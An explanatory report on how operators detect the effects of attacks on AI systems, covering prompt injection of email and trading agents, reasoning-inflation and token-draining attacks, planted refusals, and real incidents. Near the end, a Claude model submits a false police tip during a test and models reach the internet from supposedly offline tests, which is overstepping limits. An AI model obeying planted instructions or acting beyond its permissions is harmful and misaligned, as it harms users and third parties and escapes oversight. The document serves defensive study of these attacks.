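The operator uses the labels to decide what to do next. In the invented example below, a user has asked the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and save the summary as a note.

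| Step | What happened | Label | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant listed the inbox and found 14 new messages | Benign | Leaves it alone |
| 2 | It opened a colleague's message about the budget | Benign | Leaves it alone |
| 3 | It opened a supplier's newsletter with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages | Injection point | Distrusts the source: quarantines the newsletter and searches other inboxes for copies |
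| 4 | It searched for the internal messages and found 212 | Hijacked | Audits the search: lists the messages it returned |
| 5 | It forwarded them to an outside address | Hijacked | Undoes what it can: blocks the address and replaces any passwords the messages contained |
| 6 | It saved the summary of the inbox | Benign | Keeps the note after checking it against the emails |

The assistant did nothing wrong at step 3, since opening the newsletter was part of its job. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would start at step 4 and might leave the newsletter in place for the next user's assistant to read. Undoing everything after step 3 would needlessly delete the summary. If the assistant had ignored the hidden text, the label at step 3 would have been "failed injection". The operator would still quarantine the newsletter but would have nothing to undo.

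The labels are also a starting point for tracing the cause, although a real investigation has to confirm them. Step 6 is labeled benign but still needs checking, because the assistant wrote the summary while the planted text was still in its context.

To label a step, DriftNet converts the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It adds four simple measurements, such as whether the arguments include an email address outside the user's contacts. A small neural network with fewer than 2 million parameters then reads all the steps together, so it can use step 3 to interpret step 5, and step 5 to confirm that the agent obeyed the text at step 3.

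Training such a detector requires thousands of labelled tasks. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to write 12,536 such tasks, with 71,024 labelled steps covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. In some attacks, the agent obeys the attacker until the task ends. In others, it obeys for a step or two and then returns to the user's task, as in the example, or works normally for a while before obeying. The set also includes attacks that the agent resists and harmless tasks that look suspicious.

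DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks in its final test and raised 14 false alarms on 947 other tasks, for an F1 score of 0.983. None of the false alarms came from a resisted attack. It identified the injection point exactly in 98.7% of successful attacks. To score how well it identified the hijacked steps, Pinjari and Saint-Germain divided the number of steps in both the true and predicted sets by the number in either. A detector that marked only step 5 in the example would score 1/2. DriftNet averaged 0.979 on this measure.

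Reading the steps together helped most when the attack was brief. A simple baseline that counted suspicious words, outside recipients and similar features caught 90.2% of attacks that controlled the agent to the end. When the agent went back to the user's task, the baseline caught only 11.1% of attacks, while DriftNet caught 98.6%. When the agent obeyed after a delay, the baseline caught 17.1% and DriftNet caught 93.2%.

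Nearly half the test tasks contained a successful attack, compared with 50 of the 10,000 tasks in the earlier one-day example. At the same error rates, that day would produce about 49 correct alarms and 147 false ones, a precision of about 25%. Changing the alarm threshold would not help much, because DriftNet made most of its errors with high confidence. It gave 11 of its 12 missed attacks an attack probability below 0.12.

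In most of those missed attacks, the agent had done something that involved no outsider, such as freezing a card or moving an email. In nine of the 12, the text labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Those misses probably result more from mistakes in the synthetic data than from weaknesses in DriftNet.

A more serious flaw in the data is that AgentDrift's fictional people and companies tend to recur in the same kind of task. A lookup based only on which person or company the task involves, ignoring the agent's behaviour, can tell whether a task was compromised with 86% accuracy. By comparison, always answering "not compromised" would be right about 55% of the time on DriftNet's test set. DriftNet reads text containing these names, so it may have learned some of the same shortcut.

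The shortcut can't fully explain the results, since you can't tell from a name which step was hijacked. A test with the names removed would show how much the shortcut contributes, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave that for future work. All the tasks came from one model and had only 3 to 11 steps, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. The results show that a small model can learn to label steps in this data set, but not yet how well it would work on a company's real logs.

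### Asking a model to judge the record

An organisation without labelled data could give the whole record to a general-purpose language model and ask whether an attack succeeded. This method needs no training and can handle unfamiliar tools. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a benchmark on which even leading models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% when judging whether complete records were safe. That figure is not directly comparable with DriftNet's because the benchmark used different data, and newer models may do better.

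Judges may confuse suspicious content with a successful attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a judge to screen their synthetic tasks and found that it misjudged harmless ones that looked suspicious. Locating the mistake is harder still. They cite a study of failures in teams of agents, with no attacker involved, in which the best automatic method found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Judges are therefore better suited to choosing which records a person should read than to deciding what to undo.

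Another way to use the record is to check it against explicit rules. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns an agent's steps into a graph of which prompts, tool results and files each action depended on, then checks the graph against security rules before each tool runs. A rule could, for example, forbid sending private messages to an address that came from an untrusted email. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate to 3%, while the share of tasks completed fell by only about 1%. Its weakness is that it has to infer many of the connections, because a log shows what the model read but not which parts affected the next action.

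### Checking what happened outside the agent

To find out whether a tool call had an effect, the operator needs to check the systems that the agent can change, for example whether the mail server sent the file, whether the customer's record is different or whether the bank made the payment. A log entry does not show whether the call had an effect, because the mail server may have rejected the message, or a defence may have blocked the call and the agent may have found another way to make it. The agent's final report is even weaker evidence, because it may leave out what the agent did for the attacker.

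*INFUSE* compares the two kinds of evidence. Its agents work in isolated computers, and before each computer shuts down, a program checks it for specific signs that the attack succeeded, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. A judge model separately reads the record of the agent's steps. Across the benchmark, the program counted 15.4% of attacks as successful and the judge counted 19.6%.

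The difference does not show which was more accurate. The program can miss harm it wasn't written to check for, while the judge counts any attack that influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if nothing outside the agent changed. An operator needs the program's result to decide what to repair, and both results to decide whether the agent is vulnerable.

External checks also show what happens after a defence blocks an action. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 14 realistic tasks, five times each, in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised effect occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it, a much better result than its blocking rates in the constructed cases suggested. The agent still did what the user had asked after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but the user did not get the intended result after any of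 the nine blocks on legitimate actions.

In the tested version, a block could also cause the agent's next tool calls to skip the usual check. Eighteen sensitive calls skipped it, and two of them had the unauthorised effect, which a count of blocked calls would not have included.

The operator of an email assistant can compare the mail server's log with what each user asked for. A request for a summary shouldn't cause the assistant to send any messages, so even one is worth investigating. When the user did ask the assistant to send something, the operator can look for recipients the user has never written to. If the assistant sends 400 messages a day and 30 go to new addresses, one person can review those 30. The operator should use records that the assistant can't edit, since a hijacked assistant with permission to delete emails could remove the messages it sent from the sent folder.

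Some attacks affect only the conversation. Microsoft describes a scenario in which a financial analyst receives a link to a genuine news article. The end of the web address, after the # symbol, contains an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. The news site never receives that part of the address, but the analyst's AI tool includes it in the prompt. The analyst may then make a decision based on a biased summary, even though the tool sends no email and changes no file.

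MELON, AttriGuard and checks on external systems would miss this attack because they are designed to detect actions. Methods that read the model's internal activity could detect it, but only if the organisation runs the model itself. Otherwise, if the tool's log includes the full address, an investigator can have the model summarise the article several times with the hidden text and several times without it. A consistent difference in tone would be good evidence that the hidden text had changed the summary.

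## Detecting slowdowns, runaway costs and blocked answers

Some attacks leave every answer correct but make the service slow or expensive, and others stop it from answering at all. OWASP, a non-profit security group, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. An operator who looks only at totals and averages can miss many of these attacks.

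| What the attacker does | Measurements that show it |
|---|---|
| Sends a flood of requests | Requests per minute, in total and per account |
| Sends a few requests that need heavy computation | Output tokens per request, response times of the slowest 1% |
| Traps an agent in a loop | Tool calls and cost per completed task |
| Runs models with stolen credentials | Spending per account and per access key |
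| Plants a document that makes a system refuse to answer | Refusal rate by topic |
| Adds text that trips a safety filter | Block rate by customer and by prompt template |
| Floods human reviewers with junk | Number and age of the cases waiting for review |

A flood of requests from one account is easy to see, but an attacker who spreads 100,000 requests over 1,000 accounts sends only 100 from each. That may look normal, so the operator has to watch the total as well. A flood may also show up mainly as a higher bill, without customers noticing anything. MITRE D3FEND notes that extra load can trigger autoscaling, in which a cloud service adds machines automatically.

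### Why averages hide a few expensive requests

Suppose a service answers 200,000 requests a day with an average of 800 output tokens each, at $10 per million tokens. That is 160 million tokens a day, which cost $1,600. An attacker then makes 1% of the requests run 20 times longer. Those 2,000 requests use 32 million tokens and the other 198,000 use 158.4 million, so the daily bill rises to $1,904. The other figures in the table are invented but plausible.

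| Measurement | Normal day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,600 | $1,904 |
| Mean output tokens per request | 800 | 952 |
| Median output tokens per request | 500 | 500 |
| Mean output tokens in the longest 1% of requests | 5,000 | 16,000 |
| Requests with more than 10,000 output tokens | 200 | about 2,200 |

The mean and the bill rise by 19%, which a busy Monday might also cause. The median doesn't change, because nearly all requests are as long as before. The attack is clear in the longest 1% of requests, and also in the slowest 1%, since response time depends heavily on the number of tokens.

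The proportional rise in the bill is the share of requests affected times one less than the multiple, here 0.01 × 19, or 19%. If the attacker reached only 0.1% of requests, the bill would rise by 1.9%, and the 99th percentile (the length that 99% of requests stay below) would hardly change. The number of requests above 10,000 tokens would still double, from 200 to 400. Counting requests above a fixed length is therefore a better alarm for small attacks than tracking a percentile. It also detects attacks quickly. In the original example, the count would rise from about 8 an hour to about 92, so an operator could set the alarm at 30 an hour and have few false alarms.

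Delays for other users can grow much more than the bill. In the simplest queueing model, average response time is *S* / (1 − *u*), where *S* is the average time needed to process a request and *u* is the share of capacity in use. If the servers normally run at 80% of capacity, 19% more work takes them to about 95%, and average response time rises about fourfold. Real model servers process many requests at once, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a service near its capacity can become slow for everyone while its costs still look acceptable.

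Spending on stolen credentials is also hard to see in a total. If a thief uses a key that normally costs $4 a day to run $150 worth of requests, the company's daily bill rises by only 9%, but spending on that key is 37 times its normal level. Requests made at unusual hours, or to a model the key's owner has never used, are further evidence. The bill won't reveal the theft if the thief takes over machines the victim has already paid for, as in the ShadowRay attacks on AI computing clusters. The operator then needs to compare the machines' load with the number of legitimate jobs.

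### Inputs that make a model think for longer

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The user usually can't see these steps, but the operator pays for them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by planting puzzles in web pages and other text that a model reads to answer a question. The model solved the puzzles in its hidden reasoning and then answered the question normally.

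Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably because a Sudoku has many small steps that a model can check and redo. In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested nine models with a planning problem that requires many repeated calculations. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1 on 100 questions from each of two factual question sets.

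| | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attack | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 570 | 7,150 (13 times) | 160 | 7,440 (46 times) |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 70 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 91% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

On a third set, made up of questions about long stories, the largest increase for any model was 12-fold. A user who saw only the answers would have had no reason to complain. Three filters for unsafe text and planted instructions, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the attacks tested on them.

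The operator needs to log the number of reasoning tokens for each request. This number appears in the bill even when the provider hides the reasoning. If the most expensive requests all retrieved the same web page, running a few of the questions with and without that page would show whether the page raised the cost.

In 2026, Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents. A puzzle planted in a skill file (instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the code still passed all its tests. Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens per question under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Part of that difference could be because the newer model reasons longer about everything.

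An attacker with an account can also directly send prompts that take a lot of computation to answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that trigger very long reasoning. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the prompts produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests. In a simulation where 10% of traffic was malicious and responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens, the attack took up 64.3% of computing time and roughly halved the number of normal requests the service could handle. A detector that examined both prompts and responses caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

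The strength of such an attack depends on how it reaches the model. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb against o1 in their own setting, the amount of reasoning rose by only about 12%. Operators should therefore measure the effect on their own systems before relying on any published multiple.

Limits on the number of requests give little protection, because each request can take so much computation. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that an attack well within a typical limit of ten requests a minute cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. According to a later review of the work, the researchers ran the test on their own deployment, so a large commercial service would probably be harder to overload.

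Poisoned training data can have a similar effect. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a backdoor that, when the model reads the trigger, makes it write without stopping. It worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. An operator could detect this by counting the responses that end only because they reach the maximum length.

### Loops and growing histories in agents

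An agent multiplies costs in another way, because each call to the model normally includes the results of all earlier tool calls. If the first input has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* calls is

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

If *P* and *T* are both 1,000, 10 calls use 55,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total.

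Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, built malicious tools that exploit this growth. In one example, a user asks for a report and the search tool returns a long list of partial matches with a note to continue on page 2. The agent keeps asking for the next page, and each request is billed for all the earlier pages again. In 243 runs with six families of models, total input was up to 14,293 times the first input, partly because the first inputs were tiny. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine harmless sessions.

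The increase may be smaller in practice. *Clawdrain* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious add-on for the OpenClaw assistant multiplied token use six- or sevenfold in a realistic deployment.

Some software checks for loops by looking for repeated actions. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool call and its arguments into a short fingerprint, keeps the last 20, and detects that it is stuck within three repetitions. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shopping agent that was trained on poisoned data to click a dead button forever. The fingerprint check would stop that agent, but it would miss the search tool above because the page number changes in every call.

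A better way to detect that attack is to measure how much the input grows from one call to the next. Zhang, Xia and colleagues raised an alarm when the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or by more than three times the size of the first input, ignoring growth below 2,000 tokens. This rule fired on only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. An attacker who knew the rule could add 9,999 tokens each time. In a simulation of this tactic, a separate limit on the size of each input stopped the attack at the third call.

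The operator should also compare costs with completed tasks. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that draws an agent into a long chain of tool calls, then lets it finish the task correctly. The share of tasks completed would look normal, but the number of tool calls and the cost per completed task would be unusually high.

### Refusals that an attacker causes

A retrieval system fetches documents for a model to use in its answers. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one planted document can stop such a system from answering a chosen question. A business owner might use this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

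The planted document starts with the question so that the system retrieves the document. The rest is a string of 50 tokens that the attacker improves by trial and error until the model outputs a statement that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe. The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of two collections, with six small and medium-sized open models. Depending on the combination, it blocked 28–73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. In tests of ten questions each, it blocked three with GPT-4o mini, one with GPT-4o and three with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

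The system retrieved these documents for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for any other question, so the overall refusal rate barely changes. Suppose a system refuses 2% of 200,000 questions a day, and an attacker blocks one question that 100 customers ask. Total refusals rise from 4,000 to about 4,100, or from 2% to 2.05% of all questions, while the refusal rate for that question rises from 2% to nearly 100%.

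Refusals are hard to count because models word them in many ways. In one case, software that compares the meanings of texts scored a long apology that gave no answer as more similar to the correct answer than to the refusal the attacker wanted. Shafran and colleagues instead had a model judge whether each response answered the question. To find the cause of a refusal, an operator can rerun the question several times, leaving out a different retrieved document each time. If the system answers when one document is left out, that document is worth inspecting.

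The trial and error can also reveal the attacker, who had to ask the same question roughly 5,000 times, over about 160 rounds with 32 versions of the document in each. But a simpler document that told the model to ignore everything else and refuse needed no preparation and worked up to 90% of the time against some models.

Refusals can also rise without a carefully optimised document. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines models that refuse harmless questions because the retrieved text contains harmful material. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) covers systems that fail without refusing, which a refusal count misses. The only sign of these failures may be customers asking the same question again or switching to a human agent.

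Safety filters give attackers another way to block users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that makes a filter treat any request as unsafe. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker has to insert this text into the victim's requests, for example by hacking the template that the victim's software wraps around every prompt. The attack blocked less than 16% of legitimate requests against GPT-4o, and it worked best on short requests.

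If the attacker targets a single customer, the overall block rate may barely change, but that customer's own block rate would rise noticeably. When many requests fail, Zhang, Xiong and Mao recommend inspecting the whole path of a request by hand. A quick first test is to resend some blocked requests without the template.

Filters that reason before deciding can also become a bottleneck. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made such filters use 13–63 times as many tokens and slowed agents by up to 148 times. Agents wait for the filter before each action, so one planted document can hold up every agent that shares the filter. The operator should time the filter separately from the model, or staff may spend hours looking for a fault in the wrong component.

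### Junk that exhausts human reviewers

An attacker can overload human reviewers as well as machines by sending false abuse reports or harmless text that triggers a detector. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and normally receive 900. If an attacker adds 300 junk cases a day, the backlog grows by 200 cases a day. After ten days, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new report of real harm may wait two days if staff work through the queue in order.

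The age of the oldest unread case is a more direct sign of the problem than the number of alarms. The share of cases that reviewers confirm will also fall. If 90 of the normal 900 cases are real, 300 extra false cases lower the share from 10% to 7.5%. A badly adjusted detector would cause the same drop, so staff need to check whether the extra cases come from a few accounts or use similar wording. Grouping near-identical cases lets one person dismiss hundreds at once, but an attacker could hide a real attack in a group, so someone should still read a few cases from each one.

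### Launches, faulty updates and outages

All these measurements also change for reasons other than attacks, so an operator who assumes an attack may block real customers. The pattern of the change usually helps narrow down the cause.

| Explanation | Typical pattern | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | More requests from many accounts, with normal length and more completed tasks | Compare the timing with the launch and with new sign-ups |
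| Faulty update | A sudden change for everyone on the new version | Send the same requests to the old version |
| Provider outage | Errors and delays on all requests to one provider, with normal token counts | Send a short test request, and look at the provider's status page |
| Attack | Extra cost or refusals concentrated in certain accounts, documents or prompts | Remove what the affected requests have in common and run them again |

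Sending the same short test question every minute helps locate the cause of a slowdown. If the answer takes ten seconds instead of one, the whole service is slow. If it still takes one second while some customers wait a minute, their requests are the likely cause.

These patterns can overlap. An attacker may wait for a launch, when staff expect heavy traffic. An outage can also cause a flood of requests. If every customer's software retries a failed request three times, the number of requests quadruples.

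High costs are especially hard to attribute to an attack when the system is an agent, because agents also run up large bills without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023–2026 in which agents overspent in real use. A retry loop at a few cents per attempt can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The list doesn't show how common the problem is, because it includes only systems that overspent. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) explains one cause. After a failed tool call, the agent may send its whole history again, so a broken tool can make token use grow just as a malicious one would. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests.

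When a spending alarm goes off, staff should first stop the loop, then read the tool results that preceded the alarm. An ordinary error message repeated 40 times suggests a fault, while well-formed results that repeatedly contain instructions to take one more step are more suspicious.

### What hard limits do to detection

Timeouts, budgets and quotas reduce the damage from an attack, but they also change the measurements used to detect it. Suppose the service in the earlier example stops every response at 4,000 tokens. The 2,000 attack requests now use 8 million tokens instead of 32 million, and the bill rises by only 4%, to about $1,664. An operator watching only costs would probably miss the attack. The number of responses that reach the limit would rise by 2,000, so it needs a separate alarm.

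Timeouts can make a service under attack look faster. If the software records response times only for completed requests, the statistics leave out the slowest requests, which timed out. The operator should log each timed-out request and the number of tokens it had used by then.

Limiting an agent's steps does little to limit its costs. The three agent systems compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) had limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps, respectively. With the figures used above, 40 calls would consume 820,000 input tokens. A much lower limit stops legitimate work. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues allowed only five consecutive tool steps, the limit interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks in one test, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps.

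Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, instead limit the total input and output tokens an agent can use across all its calls. This sets a firm limit on cost, but an attacker can then cause an outage by using up the budget before the agent finishes. Legitimate tasks can also exhaust the budget. With a fixed budget of $0.10 per task, an agent in Zhang, Xia and colleagues' tests completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the budget could rise to $0.16 as independent checks confirmed that the agent was making progress. The test used a single small model, but it suggests that reaching the budget is weak evidence of an attack unless the agent has also stopped making progress.

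Cutting off a safety filter creates a harder choice. If the filter runs out of tokens before it decides, the system can either allow the action, which lets an attacker bypass the filter, or block it, which lets an attacker stop legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues found no simple solution. Either way, the log should record that the filter did not finish, as well as whether the system allowed or blocked the action.

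Per-task limits also don't cap total spending. An attacker who starts 10,000 tasks and keeps each one just under $0.10 can spend nearly $1,000 without setting off a per-task alarm. Only a running total for each account, or for each tool the tasks share, would reveal this spending and where it went.

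## How real effects came to light

In most of the real incidents below, people outside the company that ran the system found the problem, which took them anywhere from hours to many months.

### Grok's altered instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The new prompt included an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

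Users could see that something was wrong without a detector. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the off-topic replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the prompt change had bypassed its review process.

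xAI could date the edit to within minutes, so some record of it existed. In the statement the press quoted, the company did not say when its staff noticed or whether an alarm had gone off. A program that compared the prompt in service with the last approved version every few minutes would have detected the change whatever it said. That matters because a subtler edit, such as an instruction to favour one brand of headphones, would have left the baseball answer looking normal.

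### The wiping prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, a hacker added a prompt to the extension that told an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources. According to the hacker's account in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker first submitted code on 13 July, and Amazon released version 1.84.0, with the prompt in it, on 17 July.

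AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) on 23 July, six days after the release. It initially credited security researchers with reporting an attempted change and said that no end users had been affected. Two days later, AWS said that an overly permissive access token had let the attacker commit the code and that an automatic process had included it in the release. AWS also said that customers had received the code, but a syntax error had stopped it from running.

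The attack reached customers but had no effect because of the attacker's mistake. The code's failure to run also suggests that no test executed it before release. Comparing each release's contents with the list of approved changes would have been a better check, since it would also have caught malicious code that worked.

The hacker told the press about the attack. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker aimed to expose what they called Amazon's "security theater". The hacker also wanted to see whether Amazon would own up, and Kevin McLaughlin of The Information judged that it had failed that test.

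In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a demonstrated flaw that let a single planted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. No attacker is known to have exploited it.

### Seven months inside exposed AI clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Its job-submission interface does not check who is submitting a job, so anyone who can reach it can run commands on those machines. Ray's developer, Anyscale, regards this as a feature and tells users to keep Ray on a protected network, but many users left it open to the internet.

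In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers used such clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal password hashes. The machines also exposed credentials for databases, cloud accounts and payment services. The attackers could also have tampered with models, but the documented effects are theft and lost computing power.

Oligo Security discovered the campaign and made it public in March 2024. The oldest trace it found was a connection from 5 September 2023 that gave an attacker remote control of a cluster, so Oligo estimated that the attackers had had access for at least seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay* also dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

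Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs, and on some victims' clusters it listed the commands that had stolen the passwords. An owner could have found the intrusion without special tools by checking this history for jobs that no colleague had submitted. Many vulnerability scanners ignored the weakness because the official catalogue marked it as disputed, and all 59 antivirus engines that scanned one of the attackers' scripts failed to flag it.

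*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo identified it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers took only about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied. An operator who relied on Ray's figure would have thought the GPUs were idle. The operator could have checked that figure against power consumption or the GPU maker's own monitoring tool, neither of which depends on Ray.

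### Audits of planted claims

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They work for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

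*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenged this result. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions on 22 April 2025 and judged that only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

Later audits produced very different rates. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 narratives from a sanctioned organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covered the audit, and Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* gives its figures in Latvian. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

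| Audit | Date | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Demos | July 2026 | Used the sanctioned source in a way that could spread its propaganda | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | October 2026 | Repeated a contested or false Kremlin-aligned claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

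These figures do not show a trend, because each audit used different questions and scoring. The choice of questions affects the results most. In the April 2025 study, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, 14 to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the researchers' own very specific ones. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no such citations. A user who asks about ordinary news would therefore see far fewer planted claims than the highest rates suggest.

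The researchers conclude that chatbots fall back on poor sources when good ones are missing, and that this explains their results better than deliberate manipulation. But an attacker can exploit this kind of gap, or create one by inventing a story that no reliable outlet covers. As with planted refusals, a developer could look for the cause by rerunning each question with the network's sites removed from the search results. If the chatbot still repeats the false claim, the model may have learned it in training or found it on another site.

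The audits cannot show when the first affected answer appeared, because none has data from before its own test. OpenAI told Demos that the tested model was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service. Anthropic pointed to a team that works against foreign influence operations. These replies do not show whether either company's monitoring had already flagged such answers. A developer could check for them by regularly testing its model with a reference set built from published lists of false claims.

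### Thefts through a trading agent

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to an AI agent called Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, including Grok's. In early May 2026, an attacker posted a Morse code message that Grok decoded and published as a command to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens to the attacker.

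The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reported that about $200,000 was stolen and that 80% of it had since been returned. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers had not carried that protection over to the latest version. Rerunning old attacks against each new version would have shown that the protection was missing.

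This is a well-documented effect on an agent in real use. The command appeared in a public post and the transfer on a public blockchain, so anyone could connect the two without access to the agent's logs.

A second theft is harder to explain. On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. The company stopped all transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more and reports that no alarm went off during the withdrawals. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, linked the attacker to three addresses that held $440,000.

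Yu Xian thought the attacker had again exploited Bankrbot's trust in Grok. But the post that The Merkle reproduces cites Bankrbot's own reply for this explanation, and an agent's account of its own failure is weak evidence. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of an outside login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallet's private keys in another way. Bankr's advice to create a new wallet on a clean device would also make sense if keys had leaked. The missing money proves that the attack had an effect, but the attacker may have achieved it without deceiving the agent.

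### A false police tip with no attacker

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

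According to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notification to 8 October, the day the police say they met the company.

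The *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned they already had the tip only after Anthropic told them about it, when they found it marked as spam in the site's records. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, but it also meant nobody read it and wondered who had sent it.

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found incidents dating back to April in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It later extended the review to tests that used real websites. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a scan that found four cases of models reaching the open internet from tests that were supposed to be offline.

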